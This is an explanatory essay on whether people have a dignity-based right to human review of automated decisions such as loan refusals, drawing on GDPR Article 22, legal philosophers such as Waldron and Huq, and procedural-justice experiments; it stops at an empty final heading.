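# Dignity and the right to human review of automated decisions in Europe and the United States

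## What is a right to human review, and what is it for?

A right to human review entitles people to have a human reconsider a decision that a computer system has made about them. Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use such systems to decide, or help decide, who gets credit, a job, a benefit or release before trial. European law gives people a qualified right to have a person involved in some of these decisions, while the United States has no precise equivalent. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), found that neither European nor American lawmakers had defined such a right precisely or justified it clearly.

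Suppose a woman who runs a small delivery business asks a bank for €15,000 to replace her van, and the bank sends her a refusal letter. The same letter could result from three different processes. In the first, a scoring system compares her application with the records of past borrowers, her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the software sends the letter before anyone at the bank has seen her name. In the second, a clerk sees the score on a screen and confirms the refusal within ten seconds. In the third, a loan officer with the authority to lend despite the score meets her and hears that her income dipped for a year while she nursed her father. The officer considers this but refuses because the repayments would take too much of her current income.

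The scoring system's refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. It is also a solely automated decision, one in which no person plays a meaningful part, and the main European right applies to decisions of this kind. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a human took part, but the clerk would have confirmed an acceptance just as quickly. Approving a system's output without assessing it is rubber-stamping, and a rubber-stamped decision is still solely automated. The clerk's fault was looking only at the score, not taking just ten seconds, which may be all an experienced clerk needs to see that a form lacks a signature.

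Scholars draw this line in different places. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as a "human in the loop", including the clerk. They chose this broad definition because they want to study laws that put people into decisions without making sure that those people can achieve anything. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, count only people who have some meaningful discretion over the case. They would group the clerk with a chatbot that passes for a human, because both give the appearance of human judgment without exercising any. European data protection regulators take a similar view in guidance that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The broad term "human involvement" covers both the clerk and the officer, whether or not either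 did any good.

Neither definition covers the people who built the system. Someone chose the records the software learned from, and someone at the bank set the cut-off, so even the refusal by score alone depends on human judgment. Huq concludes that a demand for a human decision is about timing, in that people want a person involved when the system is applied to their own case.

Timing also distinguishes human oversight from human review. In human oversight, a person watches or approves a system's outputs before they take effect, as when the officer talks to the applicant before the refusal goes out. It is human review if the applicant first receives an automatic refusal, complains, and only then meets the officer. In both cases the officer is the reviewer and the applicant is the affected person. Oversight can happen without her knowledge, but she usually has to ask for review, and the refusal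 may stand while she waits.

The van owner could suffer two kinds of harm. An outcome harm is a loss caused by a mistaken, biased or otherwise bad result. Huq gives an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. A dignitary harm is a wrong in how someone is treated, whether or not the result is worse for them. Taylor may have suffered both. It is much harder to say whether the van owner suffers a dignitary harm when the bank is right to refuse her.

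Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and many public bodies handle personal data, with heavy fines for breaches. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, contains the right concerning solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). On 21 October 2026, member states settled their position on amending EU data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but White reported that negotiations over the GDPR changes were still to come (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026).

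The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the final authority on what the GDPR means. National judges send it questions of interpretation, and its answers bind courts in every member state.

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids government to take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, essentially notice and some kind of hearing. It restrains only government, so it does not protect the van owner against a private bank. The Supreme Court has said more than once that the function of legal process is to minimise the risk of error. Crootof and colleagues trace this idea through American writing on algorithms.

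### Four entitlements under one name

People who call for "a human in the loop" may want any of four things, and an argument for one may not support another.

The main attraction of a ban on solely automated decisions is that the applicant doesn't have to do anything. The ban binds the bank even if she doesn't object or know how it decides. The bank must either give a person a real part in each such decision or stop making them. The weakness of a ban is that a bank trying to keep its costs down has a strong incentive to hire a clerk merely to approve the automated decisions and then call them human decisions.

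A right to opt out leaves the scoring system in place for everyone who does not object. To use the right, the applicant must learn about the system in time and guess whether an officer would treat her better, which she has little way of knowing. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 creates such a right or a ban. According to PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, European regulators read the article as a general prohibition that the organisation must obey even if no one objects, while Lee Bygrave and other scholars read it as a right that the person has to exercise.

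Under a right to review afterwards, a computer makes the decision and a person reconsiders it if the applicant asks. Huq treats this as an appeal, distinct from a complete opt-out. It is cheaper for the bank than having an officer see everyone, because many people who are refused will never challenge the decision. But it does not help applicants who fail to challenge a refusal because they wrongly assume that the computer must be right. European law uses review as a fallback. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated decision, the organisation must provide safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission mentions human intervention among these safeguards in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

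A duty to supervise falls on the organisation and concerns the system as a whole. The bank might have to test its scoring model before using it, audit refusals for bias, or employ staff to watch the outputs. The applicant may never hear of this, and she may have no claim of her own if the bank neglects the duty. Yet supervision can help people whom review would miss. If a bank discovers that its model marks down everyone with a gap in earnings, it can correct the fault for thousands of applicants at once, including those who would never have complained. In *Automated Decision-Making*, slides prepared for California's privacy regulator in 2022, Kaminski observed that American proposals leaned towards this kind of internal risk management and lacked individual rights.

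### Three reasons to regulate

Which entitlement makes sense depends on what is wrong with leaving the decision to the scoring system. In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sorted the objections into instrumental, dignitary and justificatory groups.

The instrumental reason for regulation is that it can prevent bad results such as error and discrimination. Kaminski regards this as the dominant rationale and connects it with system-wide tools such as technical requirements, audits and oversight boards. On this view, the officer's involvement is justified only to the extent that her conversations lead to fewer wrong decisions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and they may not. An officer who turns down sound borrowers because she dislikes their manner adds to the number of wrong decisions.

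The dignitary reason starts from the idea that a person deserves respect as a whole and free individual. Kaminski finds three different arguments here. The first, which she describes as largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a human being inherently treats that person as an object. The second is that a system which judges by correlation fails to treat people as individuals. The bank refuses the van owner, for example, because of what other people with gaps in their earnings did with their loans. The third is that profiling undermines autonomy, because it narrows the choices people see and, when done in secret, leaves them open to manipulation.

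Only the argument about objects is an objection to machine decision-making itself. The complaint about correlation would apply equally to a human officer who only looked up the applicant's occupation in a printed table of default rates. The worry about secret profiling is at least as much a reason to require disclosure as to require a human reviewer. Some scholars reject the argument about objects outright. Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, dismissed it as "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic".

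The justificatory reason concerns whether the bank can defend its decision with acceptable reasons. Suppose the applicant's score fell because she filled in the form at two in the morning, and people who apply at that hour do default more often. The prediction may be accurate, but the bank would have trouble giving her the hour of her application as a reason. Kaminski ties this concern to the rule of law and to the legitimacy of the decision-making system as a whole. She adds that people can consider additional facts when ignoring them would be unfair, such as that a speeding driver was on the way to a hospital. A machine might not identify such a fact as relevant.

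Reasons also help the person who receives them. As Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who knows why she lost can decide whether to live with the decision or how best to fight it. The explanation has to be true to serve that purpose. If the clerk makes up a plausible story about cash flow to explain the bank's refusal, the applicant gets a reason that played no part in the decision.

Kaminski concludes that no single approach can meet all three concerns. She wants both system-wide regulation and individual rights, and argues that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. But in the 2022 slides she called a human in the loop the "least sophisticated" way to govern automated decisions and probably the most problematic. A right to contest a refusal and hear the grounds for it requires much more of the bank than a rule that an employee must be present.

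Huq is more sceptical. He examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision, mainly in government: accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment, and effects on society at large. He found that none of them generally justifies such a right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with built-in protections for due process, privacy and equality. Much of the disagreement is about how strong the non-instrumental reasons are once better machines have removed the instrumental one.

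### Holding the result fixed

People seldom object to how a decision was made when they got the result they wanted, so complaints about the process usually come with complaints about the result. One way to separate them is to hold the result fixed and ask whether anything of value is still lost. Suppose the bank was right that the van owner could not have kept up the payments, and she would have received the same refusal on the same day whether the scoring system, the clerk or the officer had decided. Anything she gained by meeting the officer would then have to be something other than a better decision about her loan.

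If she gained nothing, human review has only instrumental value. It matters only insofar as it leads to better decisions, and evidence about error rates can settle how much. If she gained something, the bank may have wronged her by leaving the refusal to software, even though the refusal was correct. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of AI in courtrooms, draws the same distinction. It argues that a litigant's power to contest has instrumental value because it corrects errors, and intrinsic value because it respects the litigant's dignity.

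A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, gives an example that fits the test almost perfectly. A student writes a creative essay for a standardised test, receives a perfect score, and is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. Her complaint cannot be about error, because her score could not have been higher. It is less clear how far the example applies to other automated decisions. The student wrote for a reader and had none, whereas few people fill in a loan application for a reader's enjoyment. She might also be disappointed without anyone having wronged her.

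Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong dignitary argument, that a person's presence in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker one, that the value lies in what the person does, such as considering circumstances or giving the applicant a voice. If the strong argument is right, even the clerk should improve a little on the scoring system alone. If only the weaker one is right, the clerk adds nothing and could leave the applicant worse off than automation alone would. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that a false appearance of human judgment risks a dignitary injury of its own and takes away a meaningful chance to contest the decision, because people do not know what they are dealing with.

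The test is easy to misapply, because a strict comparison has to hold later results fixed too. If the officer mentions that a second year of accounts would change the answer, and the applicant comes back a year later and gets her van, the meeting has helped her a great deal, but the benefit is a better result at a later date. Similarly, an explanation that exposes a mistake has instrumental value, so the justificatory case needs some value that remains when there is no mistake to expose.

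The bank also cannot run the test on its own files, because it does not know in advance which of its refusals are right. A procedure that adds nothing for an applicant whom the bank has judged correctly may still be worth having for the sake of those it has misjudged. Even when the test does show a loss, using human review to prevent it has drawbacks. Officers' time costs money, which other borrowers pay in interest, and if the officers judge less accurately than the software, some applicants will get a hearing but lose a loan that the score alone would have given them.

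## Can a correct automated decision still wrong the person it concerns?

Suppose again that the bank was right about the van owner, and that the scoring system, the clerk and the officer would all have refused her. The bank may still have wronged her, because people can wrong one another without making anything turn out worse. A doctor who reads an anaesthetised patient's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. There are four arguments that leaving a serious decision to software can be a wrong of this kind, each starting from a different idea of what decision-makers owe the people they decide about.

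### Treating a person as a thing

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never only as a means. The argument from this principle starts from the premise that deciding something important about a person without recognising her as a person amounts to treating her as a thing. Software computes a number from the fields on a form and does not recognise anyone. If a bank uses it to refuse an application that no one at the bank reads, no one there recognises the applicant as a person. The bank therefore treats her as a thing, whether or not the refusal is correct. German constitutional lawyers draw on the same idea when they say that the state must not make a person a mere object.

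The argument does not depend on a mistake, so it passes the fixed-result test if its premises are true. But institutions constantly deal with people through rules and devices that cannot recognise anyone, usually without insulting them. A cash machine that refuses a withdrawal from an empty account does not degrade the customer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people may even prefer full automation when the stakes are very high, as with some lotteries, because they want nobody to judge who deserves what. If a hospital had one dose of a drug and six patients who needed it equally, choosing by random draw might be more respectful than having a doctor meet each patient and pick a favourite.

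A defender of the argument can answer that neither case involves assessing the person. The cash machine checks a balance and the draw gives everyone the same chance, whereas the bank judged the applicant's reliability and prospects. That difference is real, but it changes the complaint to one about assessing her without attending to what she might say for herself, and the ten-second clerk does the same. The philosopher Edmund Pincoffs, whom Huq cites, thought that letting people take part in a decision gives definite content to the rule against treating them as mere means. Kant's principle requires the bank to treat the applicant as a person, but showing which procedures do that takes a further argument.

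### Having a view to present

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) made such an argument in his Tanner Lectures. He began with the history of the word "dignity", which once meant the high rank of a few people. He argued that modern law extended that rank to everyone rather than abolishing it.

One of his cases concerns a debt. In 1606 officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in London, touched her with their mace, and held her for seven or eight days until she paid a creditor who claimed £1,000. The Star Chamber, a royal court, ruled the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity as a peer, and punished the creditor severely. She may well have owed the money. The officers still wronged her by treating someone of her rank that way, and today nobody may seize any debtor like that.

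Waldron thinks hearings have a similar history. Some societies trusted high-ranking people to speak for themselves but refused to listen to those at the bottom, and ancient Athenian law required slaves to give evidence under torture. When officials apply a rule to a person today, she probably has her own view of how it fits her conduct. An official who decides without letting her present that view treats her as though she had none, like a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A solely automated decision made without submissions from her treats her the same way, so it wrongs her even if her view would not have changed the outcome.

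In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron lists ten procedures that government should follow before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and legal argument, and reasons that respond to what the person argued. He criticizes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz for defining courts only by their output, binding decisions about how rules apply. A secret commission that never let anyone speak could meet those definitions. Waldron believes most people would deny that a country run by such commissions had a legal system. A commission and a proper court might issue identical judgments, but in his view only the court would treat people as "beings capable of explaining themselves".

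His best example is the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, where detainees demanded a chance to answer the evidence against them before a proper tribunal. Their demand made equal sense whether the evidence would have condemned or cleared them.

A hearing can matter even if we stipulate that it does not change the result, because it could have done so. The officer listened to the van owner's account of nursing her father, and a better account might have won her the loan. The clerk had no interest in hearing it, and nothing she said could have changed the clerk's decision. The fixed-result test requires only that the two refusals match, so one can follow a real hearing and the other a sham.

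A harder objection is that a right to be heard may not require a human listener. When Waldron wrote, no software could follow an argument. The bank could now use a language model to read the applicant's account of her bad year, question her about it, and answer her point by point. If the bank also let the model change the outcome, she would have much of what Waldron wants.

One reply is that only a person can listen. On this view, respect is something one person shows another, so a system that processes a person's words shows her none, however apt its answers. Waldron's list offers some support, because it includes a legally trained judicial officer. But his account of why hearings matter points the other way, since he locates respect in how an institution proceeds and says little about what the judge feels. A bored judge still gives a hearing if he takes the evidence and answers each argument.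 If respect depends on the procedure, software might conduct part of it without insult, as long as the institution remains bound to respond. Waldron had no reason to address this, since he had only human tribunals in mind. His argument establishes a claim to a hearing, but it establishes a claim to a human listener only if one also accepts that being heard requires a person to listen.

The argument also gives little support to human oversight that the applicant never sees. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that writing on the control of AI usually centres on the professional who operates the system. Ji thinks it also matters whether the person subject to the decision has a chance to understand and question it. An employee who checks refusals out of the applicant's sight may catch mistakes, but the applicant still hasn't presented a case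 to anyone.

Waldron was writing about government and law, so his argument applies less directly to the bank. A welfare office that stops a payment applies a legal rule to someone's conduct, and that person can argue about whether the rule fits. The bank is mostly deciding whether a deal is worthwhile, and businesses turn down deals every day without hearing arguments. The van owner's claim to a hearing is therefore weaker than a benefit claimant's, though the more she depends on banks for her living, the less the bank's decision looks like an ordinary commercial choice.

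Hearings can also reduce the respect that law shows people by being predictable. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that clear, public and stable rules respect people by letting them understand the rules and steer their own conduct. To judge someone by an unpublished rule, he wrote, conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination". Jeremy Waldron's *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012) extends this idea to the way a legal system presents its requirements and even to the way it uses force. Waldron admits that this kind of respect conflicts with the kind hearings show, because arguments in hearings make the law less predictable. An automated rule that everyone can read in advance does well by Fuller's standard, while a secret scoring model and a loan officer who follows her own unwritten standards both do badly.

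### Judging the person by the group

A common complaint about scoring systems is that they judge people by what others have done. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) examines the ideal behind this complaint, which he calls individual justice. It requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A scoring system can only generalise from earlier cases, and Binns concludes that only human judgment can serve individual justice in any meaningful way. If the van owner was entitled to individual justice, the bank denied her something she was due, even though other borrowers' records correctly predicted hers.

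Katrina Geddes finds the same conflict in the courts. In *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), she argues that legal judgments have historically drawn their credibility from close examination of the individual, whereas predictive algorithms draw theirs from data about populations. She considers judges' growing use of these algorithms incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

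The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that even good judgment often depends on sound generalisations. When the officer thinks that one bad year caused by a family illness is less worrying than a slow decline in trade, she is drawing on what she knows about other borrowers. Evidence that looks individual often also rests on a generalisation. For example, a court believes an eyewitness partly because people who stand close by in good light usually see correctly.

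Human officials also generalise about people, so if generalising wrongs people, human decisions can wrong them too. A right to a human decision would then replace a large set of past cases that an auditor can inspect with the smaller, vaguer set in an officer's memory. Huq adds that although humans usually consider the individual facts and machines use statistics, this division is not necessary. A system might analyse an applicant's own accounts while a hurried officer judges her by her postcode.

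Defenders of individual justice can reply that human judgment is open-ended, since the officer can notice and ask about a fact that nobody thought to put on the form. This matters a great deal in practice, but mainly because the new fact may change the decision. If the decision stays the same, the applicant gains only the knowledge that someone considered her own story and found it insufficient. That knowledge may be worth having, but Waldron's argument already accounts for its value.

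The ideal has more independent force when a decision blames someone for a past act. In the 1945 Massachusetts case *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a driver said a bus had forced her into a parked car at night. Her main evidence that the bus was the defendant's was that no other company was licensed to run a route on that street. The court held that mathematical chances were not enough to make the company liable. The bus may well have been the company's, but many people share the court's discomfort with a finding based only on odds, even if it is correct.

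Huq explains this discomfort with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but if the screen had been red, only the friend would have known. Evidence about claimants in general has the same weakness as the owner's evidence. If nine in ten people with a certain pattern of deposits are committing fraud, the pattern points to fraud whether or not this claimant has committed it.

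Huq grants the difference but thinks it mainly concerns deterrence. People have less reason to obey a rule if officials will blame them on probability alone, whatever they do. He says deterrence is the state's interest and gives an individual no grounds for complaint. But a guilty claimant condemned on probability alone does seem to have a fair complaint, because the office would have condemned her even if she had been innocent, so her own conduct played no part in its finding. Huq allows that our practices of blame may call for evidence that depends on what the person did, but he notes that most of the state's present uses of machine learning involve predictions, not findings about the past. Software can also supply the right kind of evidence, such as a record of a transfer that only this claimant could have made, and replacing it with a human investigator doesn't rule out a finding based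 on probability alone.

### Being judged by someone who could be judged

The most direct argument for a human decider comes from two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They start from the idea that citizens of a democracy rule themselves. Self-rule requires that the people who pass judgment could also have to face it. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be tried under the same laws, and this is part of what makes the verdict an act of the community rather than a power imposed on it from outside. Because a machine cannot be a defendant, a machine that convicted people would breach the conditions of self-rule, however accurate it was.

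They take the criminal jury as their main example. They consider role reversal one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't think it explains why juries arose. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue for keeping some judgments human even if machines became better in every respect that a utilitarian could measure. They call their reason "deontic", meaning that it rests on duty rather than consequences, and it does not depend on machines making errors.

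However, the roles are often barely reversible even when a human is judging. A well-paid judge who sentences a homeless man for stealing food will almost certainly never be in his position. If legitimate judgment requires a real prospect of changing places, a great many human judgments already fail. Requiring only that the law would apply to the judge as well seems too weak to matter much to the defendant.

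Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's defenders can say that role reversal is still a worthwhile ideal even if courts serve it badly. A jury from the defendant's own district comes closer to it than a judge does, and a state can recruit its judges more widely, but no reform could make software liable to imprisonment. That is a fair answer, but it shifts some of the blame from automation to the privileged backgrounds of judges. It also leaves open whether role reversal must happen at the moment of decision, since the legislators who adopt an automated speeding penalty are liable to receive it themselves.

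Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects on different grounds. He argues that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve these ends in other ways. Democracy may then require role reversal only from human judges. For instance, if judges are exposed to their own law to stop them from favouring themselves, a machine with no interests of its own might not need that restraint. The argument for role reversal withstands this objection if self-rule is valuable in itself and not merely as a means of restraining judges. Whether self-rule has that value is a question about democracy that the fixed-result test cannot answer.

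Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later article gives role reversal a second purpose: making mercy possible. A judge who can imagine herself in the defendant's place may spare him a punishment he deserves. They hold that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. One reason to agree is that an instruction to be lenient in listed circumstances would just be a milder rule. Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. But a person with no right to mercy might still have a right to ask for it from someone able to grant it. The greater problem is that mercy matters mainly because it changes sentences. If the sentence is held fixed, only the chance to plead remains, and that is again a form of hearing.

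None of this helps the van owner much, because her bank does not act in the name of the citizens. Its refusal is therefore not an act of self-rule, whether a person or a machine makes it.

### Huq's objections to the argument from dignity

Huq complains that people use the word "dignity" before deciding what they mean by it, though he does not deny that dignity matters. He cites a 2011 survey which found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses. He also argues that objections based on dignity do not apply only to machines.

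1. Existing law is a rough guide to how much weight people give to participation for its own sake, and it gives that interest little. The clearest apparent example is the right of American criminal defendants to represent themselves. Huq interprets it as a by-product of the right to choose who speaks for you.
2. Dignity might instead require that people hear and understand the reasons for a decision. But humans are often as opaque as machines, and a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.
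3. Those who appeal to dignity assume that a human decider shows a person more respect. In a mass system such as welfare, the opposite may be true. A powerful stranger goes through your failings, perhaps in public and perhaps with dislike, and sorts you in a few minutes.
4. A machine is impersonal and does not pass judgment on anyone's character. Some people may keep more of their standing if no human examines them at all.
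5. What is left is a bare wish for a human to talk to. The next generation may not share it, and Huq doubts that something close to an "aesthetic preference" can support a right.

The points about welfare offices are persuasive against the view that a human presence is enough for respect, but less so against Waldron. Some surgeons bully their patients into signing consent forms, and nobody concludes that consent is unimportant. If hearings humiliate people, that is a reason to hold better hearings or let people choose a written one. Huq also describes how an encounter feels, whereas Waldron's claim is about how an institution should treat people, whatever they feel.

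The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argued that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance rests on her taking part as a morally responsible equal. Huq concedes in a footnote that examples from existing law probably cannot refute this argument, and that he has no complete theory of the state's legitimacy with which to answer it. He does not find it compelling, but someone who does can accept everything he says about rude officials and confusing courts without giving up Allan's argument.

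Huq's argument about reasons is weaker. Schauer, who defends generalisation, also wrote that giving reasons shows respect for a person and opens a conversation with her. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that automated decisions have reasons, because the designers had reasons for their choice of data and goal. But the designers settled those reasons before the van owner applied. They can justify the cut-off to her, but they cannot reply to what she says about her own case, which Waldron's list requires.

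In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines an AI system that accurately predicts how a good human judge would decide a case. The system relies on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs. The result is the same but the right reasons are missing, so the example is itself a fixed-result test. Language models now write out long arguments before they answer, which makes it harder to say that they merely match patterns, but it remains uncertain how far those arguments produce the answers. The same uncertainty applies to a human judge who decides on a hunch and writes the opinion afterwards. In both cases, the affected person would have reasons she could examine but no assurance that they were the real reasons for the decision.

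### Whether respect requires accuracy

The procedures imagined so far have all reached the same result. In practice their results differ, and some people who get a hearing will receive a worse decision than they would have without one. Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 claims, all from people entitled to payment. Its software would wrongly refuse 20, while its caseworkers, who meet every claimant, would wrongly refuse 50. If the office chooses the caseworkers out of respect for claimants, 30 more people lose money they are legally owed.

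The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between bare harm and moral harm offers one way to think about those 30 people. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981), he described an innocent person whom a court convicts. She loses her liberty, as a guilty person would, which is the bare harm. She also suffers an injustice, the moral harm, even if the court acted in good faith and nobody ever discovers the mistake. Dworkin concluded that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for everyone. He did not conclude that they have a right to the most accurate trials possible, because no society could afford them.

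Huq argues that an error alone does not show that anyone has done wrong, since even the rule of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some false convictions. He asks instead whether the system was flawed. Dworkin agrees that a court may convict an innocent person without violating her rights, but he insists that something morally serious has still happened to her, and that whoever designs the procedure must take it into account.

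On Dworkin's account, a less accurate human procedure can be disrespectful. If the welfare office keeps its caseworkers only for the sake of appearances, it exposes 30 people to injustice without a good reason. It cannot excuse this by appealing to dignity, because those claimants have dignity too. But respect does not always require the most accurate procedure. If all 1,000 claimants have a serious claim to a hearing, the office has to weigh that claim against the injustice of wrongful refusals. Thirty wrongful refusals would count heavily against keeping the caseworkers, but one or two might be acceptable, especially if the office could quickly correct them.

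Mistakes also vary in seriousness. A false conviction labels someone a criminal, and a wrongful refusal of benefit withholds something the claimant is legally entitled to. A mistaken refusal by the bank harms the van owner considerably, but she had no right to the €15,000, so it is doubtful that she suffers much of what Dworkin meant by moral harm.

The office could also keep the software and offer a hearing only to the people it refuses. Caseworkers who can overturn only refusals cannot create more wrongful refusals, though they may pay some people who are not entitled. Huq warns that a right to human review of only one kind of result will distribute errors unevenly. How much this matters depends on whom a wrongful approval harms. An undeserved welfare payment costs each taxpayer a little, but a violent defendant released by mistake may seriously harm one person.

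### What the surviving arguments protect

Waldron's argument holds up best under the test. When government imposes a serious loss on someone without letting her answer, it does her a dignitary harm, even if the decision is correct. The argument justifies a hearing that could have made a difference and reasons that respond to what she said. It justifies requiring a human listener only if we also assume that nothing except a person can hear her. The Kantian argument is useful mainly for explaining why this matters. Individual justice separately requires that the evidence for an accusation depend on what the accused person did.

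Only the argument from role reversal requires the decider to be human. It is convincing for criminal courts if one accepts its account of democracy, but it barely applies to a bank. The van owner's strongest claim is therefore modest. She can ask the bank to do two things that the clerk's ten-second review does not: tell her truthfully why it refused her and, if the decision matters enough to her livelihood, consider her answer.

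## Do people feel less respected when a machine decides?

The dignity arguments concern what the bank owes the van owner, however she feels about the refusal. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people feel about such decisions in a field called procedural justice research, which started with human judges, police officers and managers. For *Why People Obey the Law*, Tom Tyler, a leading figure in the field, surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago. He found that their view of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, and less on whether they had won. Three things mattered a lot: whether people could put their side (voice), whether the official seemed unbiased (neutrality), and whether the official treated them with respect.

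Experimental evidence suggests that people value both the chance to speak and influence over the result. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, reports an experiment on students who had to meet a work target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke too late rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, but less fair than those who spoke in time. This is close to a laboratory version of the fixed-result test. Lind and Tyler's explanation was that an official who listens shows people that they count as full members of the group.

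### The machine, the refusal and the silence

When software rejects an applicant without explanation, the applicant may resent the use of software, the rejection or the lack of an explanation. Researchers can tell these causes apart only if they vary each one separately.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about invented automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Several found the decisions demeaning. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and another called the computer rude. But every decision in the study was automated and went against the person, so the study can't show whether a refusal from a human would have felt less demeaning. In an online follow-up with 325 people, those who thought a result undeserved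 usually thought the process unfair too (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also dropped a question about whether the person could express her views, partly because it fitted computers badly. Their evidence about dignity therefore comes from the 19 interviews rather than the ratings.

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared reactions to four decisions, each described as made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants thought the two equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, which people regard as mechanical. They thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, and some found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. A loan decision could fall into either group, because checking that the van owner's income covers the repayments looks mechanical, but deciding how to weigh the year she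 spent nursing her father does not.

Two studies from Macquarie University in Australia varied both who made the decision and whether the result was good. In *AI decision making with dignity?* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues used six kinds of personnel decision and asked participants whether the decider had treated them with respect. Participants generally felt more respected when a human decided and when the result was good. On some measures, they preferred good news from AI to bad news from a person. In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues found the same two preferences among people who imagined themselves as patients. Who decided mattered more for a diagnosis, but the result mattered more when scarce medical resources were being allocated. A loan is more like scarce resources than a diagnosis, so the van owner might mind being refused more than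 being assessed by software.

Disappointment explains only part of the preference for humans. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which people in the role of job applicants thought algorithmic hiring less fair whether or not they got the job. But in a separate set of six experiments with 2,794 participants, people thought an unfavourable decision fairer, and reacted less badly to it, when AI had made it.

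### A hearing before an algorithm

The third element, the chance to speak, matters most to Waldron's argument. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested it with stories about a man who seeks a refund for a camera, bail before trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The stories varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

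In the larger of two experiments, 5,086 Americans read the bail story. The human judge scored about 4.8 on average and the algorithm about 4.2. A hearing raised the score by 0.29 and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.30, with no clear difference between judge and algorithm. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about the same as a judge who offered neither, but a judge who offered both still scored higher. So software matches the human decision-maker only where the human procedure is poor, as it is at many welfare offices and lenders, which decide on paper and explain little.

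The gap was also small compared with other influences. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, replacing the human with an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.47 points. Participants rated the camera dispute at least a full point less fair than the bail or sentencing decision, even when a human decided all three.

A feature in The Nation (2026) objected that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The participants in the 2022 experiments evidently saw some point in a hearing before an algorithm, but they were judging John's hearing, not their own. When Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia analysed the fairness gap in the bail story, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had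 a voice for only 2%. The stories described both deciders as highly accurate, so many participants must not have believed this about the algorithm. The percentages assume that no unmeasured attitude affected both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. That is a strong assumption, because someone who dislikes computers might rate the algorithm lower on everything.

### Chatbots that answer

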